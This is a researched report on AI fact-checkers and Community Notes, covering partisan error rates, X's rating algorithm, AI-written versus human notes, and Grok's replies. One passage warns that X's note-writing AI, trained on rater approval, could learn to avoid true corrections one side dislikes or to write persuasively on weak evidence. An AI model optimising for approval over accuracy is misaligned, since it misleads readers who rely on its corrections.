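A single accuracy figure would not show which kinds of errors a checker makes or which political side they affect. When AlDahoul and Zaki gave commercial models claims with no profile and no search, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 called 68% to 70% of the true claims false. A useful report would give, for each side, the share of true posts that were flagged, the share of flags that were wrong, the falsehoods that were missed, and the estimated base rate of false posts. With all four measures, readers could see whether a side gets more flags because of what it posts or because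 of how the checker treats it.

Auditors can estimate some of these numbers from small samples. They need a random sample of only about 115 flags per party to detect a difference between 50% and 68% in the share of flags that are wrong. To detect a difference between 10% and 12% in the share of true posts that are flagged, they need about 3,800 true posts per party. Missed falsehoods take the most checking to find because they are rare among unflagged posts. In the example, auditors would have to check about 8,200 of Party A's unflagged posts to find 100.

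Auditors would face the old dispute about who decides what is false. Politically balanced panels of raters, such as those in the *Nature* study, are the most promising way to decide, though they will leave some posts unresolved. Auditors would also have to guess people's politics, which raises privacy concerns and can change the result, as in Renault and colleagues' study, where it ranged from 1.7 to 2.3. Publishing only totals for each side would reduce the privacy problem.

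### Declining to judge

A platform could also withhold a verdict on political posts when the checker is unsure. Suppose this removes two-thirds of the wrong flags in the two-party example and one-third of the correct ones. Party A would then have 60 correct flags and 30 wrong ones, and Party B 30 correct and about 32 wrong. The share of flags that are wrong falls from 50% to 33% for A and from 68% to 51% for B, but the gap between the parties stays at about 18 percentage points.

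Abstention can also be uneven between parties. In Yang and Menczer's tests, larger models more often declined to rate little-known sites for lack of information, while smaller models rated more of them and made more errors. Declining is more honest than guessing, but if one side relies more on small outlets, more of its accurate posts will go unlabelled. Platforms that publish error rates should therefore also publish abstention rates by party.

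How the platform shows an abstention also affects readers. If it shows nothing, they may take the missing label as approval. If it shows "unverifiable", the results from He and colleagues suggest that many will trust the post less, and in their first study this label reduced trust in true headlines more than in false ones. Lower trust may be appropriate when nobody can settle the claim yet, but when the claim is true and the checker failed to confirm it, the label is a milder form of wrongly flagging it. An operator who wanted to hurt one side could cause this by giving the checker poor sources on that side's favourite subjects.

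## AI-written notes and chatbot checks on live platforms

On X, an AI can publicly fact-check a post in two ways. It can propose a Community Note, which human raters must approve before X shows it. It can also reply as a chatbot when a user asks it a question, and nobody has to approve that reply.

### What the platforms do now

X relies on its users rather than professional fact-checkers. After buying Twitter in 2022, Elon Musk laid off many of the staff responsible for fact-checking and turned to Community Notes, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. X has accepted notes from AI writers since September 2025. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on Community Notes at X, report that the number of notes X shows each day had risen by 86% a year later. Users can also tag Grok under any post and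 get a public reply.

Meta has ended professional fact-checking in the United States and replaced it with community notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, quotes the company's figures after a year and a half: 1.4 million contributors, more than 50,000 notes (about one for every 28 contributors), and 200 million Americans who saw a note in July 2026. The figures don't include how many false posts got no note. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found that notes on Instagram covered just 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked.

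In September 2026 Meta began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. *Meta teste les Community Notes en Amérique latine* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the public can't see the test notes and that Meta is keeping its fact-checkers during the test. *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Meta wants notes to become its standard way of adding context, and that its oversight board has urged it to keep the fact-checkers as well.

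YouTube also began testing community notes in 2024, and TikTok launched its version, Footnotes, in the United States in 2025 while keeping its fact-checking partners. Most of the research is on X, which publishes its notes, ratings and ranking code.

### How X decides which notes to show

Contributors rate a note "helpful" (1), "somewhat helpful" (0.5) or "not helpful" (0). The ranking model, which Wojcik and colleagues described in 2022, predicts each rating as a sum:

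predicted rating = general level + rater term + note term + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

The general level reflects how readily people rate notes helpful overall, and the rater term is higher for a generous rater. The model estimates viewpoints from who agrees with whom, without data on anyone's politics, and gives each rater and each note a position on a line with zero in the middle. If the rater and the note are on the same side of zero, the product of their positions is positive and the predicted rating goes up. The note term is the helpfulness that generosity and shared viewpoint do not explain.

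The 2022 version worked in four steps:

1. Leave out notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten.
2. Find the values that bring the predicted ratings closest to the real ones, with a penalty for large values. The penalty is five times heavier on the general level, rater terms and note terms than on viewpoints, so the model explains a rating by viewpoint where it can.
3. Call a note helpful if its note term is at least 0.40, and not helpful if it is −0.08 or less. Anything in between needs more ratings.
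4. Drop raters whose early ratings matched these provisional results less than 66% of the time, then repeat steps 2 and 3.

In a simplified example, three notes dispute politicians' claims about crime, and each has 20 ratings. The general level is fixed at 0.3, every rater term at 0, left-leaning raters at −1 and right-leaning raters at +1. This leaves only two values to find for each note.

| Note | Left-leaning raters who said "helpful" | Right-leaning raters who said "helpful" | Note viewpoint | Note term | Shown? |
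|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0 | 0.50 | Yes |
| B | 16 of 16 | 0 of 4 | −0.50 | 0.20 | No |
| C | 20 of 20 | nobody rated it | −0.58 | 0.12 | No |

Notes A and B both have 16 helpful ratings out of 20, so a simple vote would treat them alike. But viewpoint can explain B's ratings in the model, which predicts 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for raters on the left and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for raters on the right. B's note term is therefore only 0.20.

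Note C has the lowest note term even though every rater supported it. Nobody on the right rated it, so the data fit equally well whether everyone would like the note or only the left would. The penalty on viewpoints is lighter than the penalty on note terms, so most of the support counts as partisan. Notes B and C "need more ratings", and support from raters on the right could still get either one approved.

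The current system adds more models and checks. One check blocks notes whose viewpoint is too far from zero, according to *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026). Every model still places people on a single line. Wojcik and colleagues tried adding a second line in 2022, but it barely improved the predictions. Andreou and Sirivianos used 212.9 million ratings and found a second line that did improve predictions. They interpret it as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets.

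Among heavily rated notes that caused little political division, X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little division on the second line, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. A note citing a health agency under the lemon-water post could therefore go unpublished because it divided people on the second line, even if left and right agreed about it. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful, and Andreou and Sirivianos leave open whether X should show them.

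### Helpful is not the same as true

The algorithm never checks a note against the facts. Raters on both sides can share a misconception or reject an accurate note because they think the post was a joke.

People can also organise to vote down a note. In one case described by the Columbia Journalism Review, an account called Shadow of Ezra posted a baseless claim about Jacqueline Kennedy, and a note refuting it reached helpful status in about three hours. The account then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful. About a day later the note lost its status, though it was no less accurate than before. Columbia's Tow Center found at least twenty other similar appeals by Shadow of Ezra and another channel.

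Helpfulness and accuracy often go together. Miller and colleagues cite a study by Allen and colleagues, which found that 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. That result doesn't necessarily apply to AI-written notes or to subjects where good sources are harder to find.

### AI notes and human notes on the same posts

Li and Bakker compared AI and human notes between November 2025 and January 2026. Their system used Grok to search the web and X for evidence, then GPT-5-mini to decide whether each post needed a note and, if so, to write it. GPT-5-mini rejected 29.0% of posts as unlikely to be seen as misleading and another 6.9% for lack of evidence.

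The system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on the same set of posts. The AI and human notes received 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters, who could see which notes came from an AI. Only 814 of the posts had notes of both kinds, so part of the comparison is between notes on different posts.

Among raters in the political centre, AI notes scored 0.104 higher on the scale from 0 to 1, where human notes averaged about 0.79. The advantage shrank towards the extremes, and faster on the right. If *v* is the rater's viewpoint, with negative values on the left, the fitted advantage is

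0.104 − 0.087*v* − 0.190*v*²

| Rater's viewpoint | Advantage of AI notes |
|---|---|
| −1 (far left) | 0.00 |
| −0.5 | 0.10 |
| 0 (centre) | 0.10 |
| +0.5 | 0.01 |
| +1 (far right) | −0.17 |

The values at the two ends depend heavily on the shape of the curve that Li and Bakker chose. A simpler analysis with three groups gives an advantage of about 0.10 among left-leaning and neutral raters and 0.01 among right-leaning ones. Because the advantage on the right is so small, Li and Bakker are generous in describing the AI notes as better received across the political spectrum. The advantage at the centre also falls to 0.066 in a version of the model that allows for differences between posts.

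X nevertheless showed a smaller share of the AI notes (13.07%) than of the human ones (18.02%). Timing confounds this comparison because AI writers could work on a post only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write at any time. On posts with both kinds of note, 66.0% of the human notes came first. The typical human note received 51 ratings and the typical AI note 22, and the algorithm holds back notes with few ratings. X also judged a smaller share of the AI notes unhelpful (1.12% against 4.13%), which would be expected if many had not yet received a result.

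To avoid this problem, Li and Bakker recalculated the note terms using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, a small but statistically significant difference. Slightly more of the AI notes would have passed the threshold (2.40% against 1.89%), but that gap could be due to chance. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, they rated the two equally 71.0% of the time, the AI note higher 15.8% of the time, and the human note higher 13.2% of the time.

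Raters could also tick reasons for their ratings. They credited AI notes with good sources more often than human notes (58.2% against 51.2%) and less often criticised them as argumentative or biased (15.4% against 22.3%). They more often said an AI note wasn't needed (36.6% against 25.7%), often because the system had taken a joke or an opinion literally. Critical raters called AI and human notes "incorrect" about equally often (24.0% and 22.6%). Raters seem to have preferred the AI notes for their tone and sourcing, and there is no sign that they found them more accurate.

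The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a think tank's analysis of platform-wide data from September 2025 to March 2026, found that X showed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones, the reverse of the pattern in Li and Bakker's raw rates. The most likely explanation is that AI writers and people choose different posts. AI writers work from lists of posts that users have already flagged, whereas people also write notes on obscure posts and cryptocurrency spam, where few raters see them. Li and Bakker's human notes were all on posts that their AI had also chosen, and X showed those notes at twice the rate of human notes in general. The share of notes shown is therefore a poor measure of whether AI or people write better notes.

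### Do eight bots write half of X's notes?

Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, reported that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible Community Notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. Earlier counts make this plausible. The Tow Center found eight AI accounts writing 5% to 10% of visible notes each day in late 2025, and R Street found that AI accounts wrote 13.9% of the notes shown between September 2025 and March 2026.

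AI writes a smaller share of proposed notes than of visible ones. The eight bots are also less varied than their number may suggest, because X's own team runs one AI system, the Community Writer, through several accounts. Miller and colleagues report that this system wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of visible ones in June 2026. Human note-writing was already concentrated, but much less so. In 2024, the top 1% of authors wrote almost a third of the helpful notes, according to an earlier article in Indicator.

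The Community Writer starts with posts where users have requested a note or asked Grok something like "is this true?" A model predicts which of these posts could get a helpful note. Two versions of Grok then research the post and draft notes, and other models reject drafts that raters would probably dislike. After publication, the system checks the ratings every minute and deletes a note that looks likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

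Nearly every stage of this process is designed to win raters' approval. One of the two Grok versions had extra training on what raters had found helpful. That should teach it good habits, such as citing sources and avoiding sarcasm, but it could also teach it to avoid making true corrections that one side dislikes, or to write persuasively when the evidence is weak. Miller and colleagues measure ratings, speed and views, but don't test whether the notes are accurate.

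The paper describes the AI notes as an addition to human work. Among posts with a visible note, 42% had no note proposed by a person. But the Community Writer often proposes a note first, and a person who sees a decent note may not bother to write another, so this figure can't show how many of those posts people would have written notes for without the Community Writer.

X showed 86% more notes per day in September 2026 than before AI writers arrived. If the Community Writer still wrote 52% of them, the number written by everyone else fell by about 11%. This rough estimate suggests that AI has added many notes, while human-written notes have probably fallen by at least a tenth. AI may not be the cause of that fall, since the number of active human authors was already declining in 2025.

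### Drafts that people help to revise

In February 2026, X also introduced collaborative notes, in which Grok writes a draft, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and Grok revises it. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examines all 19,146 versions of these notes up to early May, on 10,600 posts.

The feedback improved the drafts. Suggestions that challenged a draft's main claim were associated with some of the largest gains, while suggestions from people with extreme viewpoints were associated with smaller ones. Yet only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human notes over the same period. Each accepted revision counts as a new note, which probably lowers the percentage. But even if every helpful note had been on a different post, only about 3% of the posts would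 have received a visible note.

A shortage of raters seems to be the main obstacle. The median collaborative note had five raters across all its versions, while the median human note had 23. Only 40.9% of the people who rated a first version also rated the second, so each revision needed many new raters. The posts were also unusual, since 76.5% had no other note of any kind, and some may have been harder to correct or less in need of correction.

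### Asking Grok under a post

A user who tags Grok on X gets an answer without waiting for raters. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, collected 169,137 requests and replies from March to May 2025, just after X introduced this feature. People wanted to know whether something was true in 17.8% of the requests and wanted information in another 36.6%. About three-quarters of the users asked only once.

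Grok replied in a median of 2.7 minutes, but a typical request to verify a post came six hours after the post went up. Chuai and colleagues found that by six hours, misleading posts on X have already received about half of the reposts they get in their first 36 hours. The median Grok reply had 44 views and no likes.

The researchers then looked for Community Notes on the 69,157 posts that people had asked about. Users had requested notes on 11.2% of these posts, and contributors had written notes on 4.9%. Of the posts where people had asked Grok to verify something, 10.0% had a note and 2.2% had one that raters found helpful. On the other 98% or so, Grok's reply was the closest thing to a fact-check that X displayed.

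When a helpful note appeared, it came a median of 21 hours after the post, and in 85.7% of cases someone had already asked Grok about the post. The number of questions to Grok did not predict whether a post would get a helpful note, so the two systems seemed to operate independently. That has probably changed, because X now uses questions to Grok to choose posts for its AI note writers. The audience for Grok's answers may have changed too.

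Raters can stop a bad AI-written note before most people see it, but they also delay or block good ones. Grok's answers appear without this screening. Grok often disagrees with professional fact-checkers, and its operator chooses its instructions and sources. A wrong answer does limited damage if 44 people see it, but it could do much more under a popular post or if someone circulates a screenshot as proof. Notes reach a larger audience, and approval by people of different views makes any remaining error more convincing.

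### Judging before the AI speaks

Community Notes raters read the AI's argument before judging it, which puts them in much the same position as people who receive AI advice. Such people are not very good at telling right advice from wrong. Berger and colleagues tested another arrangement on their ten pooled datasets, including one on news headlines and one on deepfake videos. One person judges the item without seeing the AI's answer, and the AI judges it separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie.

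This was right more often than showing people the AI's advice in all ten datasets. The gain ranged from 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and the pooled estimate was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). It comes entirely from cases where the first person and the AI disagree:

| Type of disagreement | Cases per 100 | Final answer right with AI advice | Final answer right with a second person |
|---|---|---|---|
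| AI right, first person wrong | 21 | about 7 | about 15 |
| AI wrong, first person right | 13 | about 10 | about 6 |

Unlike someone who receives advice, the second person has no first answer to defend. But people often misjudge the same items as the AI, and when the AI was wrong, the second person sided with it slightly more than half the time. On all the items the AI got wrong, the method was 11.9 points less accurate than giving advice. It was still more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

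The people also have to know something. If each person is right with probability *h*, the AI is right with probability *a*, and their errors are independent, the method is right with probability

*ha* + *h*²(1 − *a*) + *h*(1 − *h*)*a*

If people are right 80% of the time and an AI is right 85% of the time, this comes to 91%, better than either alone. In the 2022 COVID-19 experiment, readers were right 51.5% of the time and the AI 75%, which comes to 64%, so the platform would do better to use the AI's verdict alone. The data on fake hotel reviews, where people were barely better than chance, showed something similar. There, showing people the AI's verdict with an explanation or the AI's accuracy sometimes beat the independent method.

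Berger and colleagues got these results by combining answers that people had already given on their own, so the method hasn't been tested on a live feed. X could test it by asking a few contributors whether a flagged post is misleading before showing them the AI's draft. These contributors would probably share fewer of the AI's errors than additional AIs would, and adding AIs was the remedy that did best in the simulated crowds.

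This method requires more human work and takes longer. Every item needs one person, and between 22% and 49% of items in these datasets needed a second. That is too much work for labelling a whole feed, but it might be practical for the few hundred posts a day with the most requests for a note. Even then, X would be relying on volunteers, who are scarce. Of the notes still waiting for a result in June 2026, 54% had fewer than the ten ratings they effectively needed to appear.
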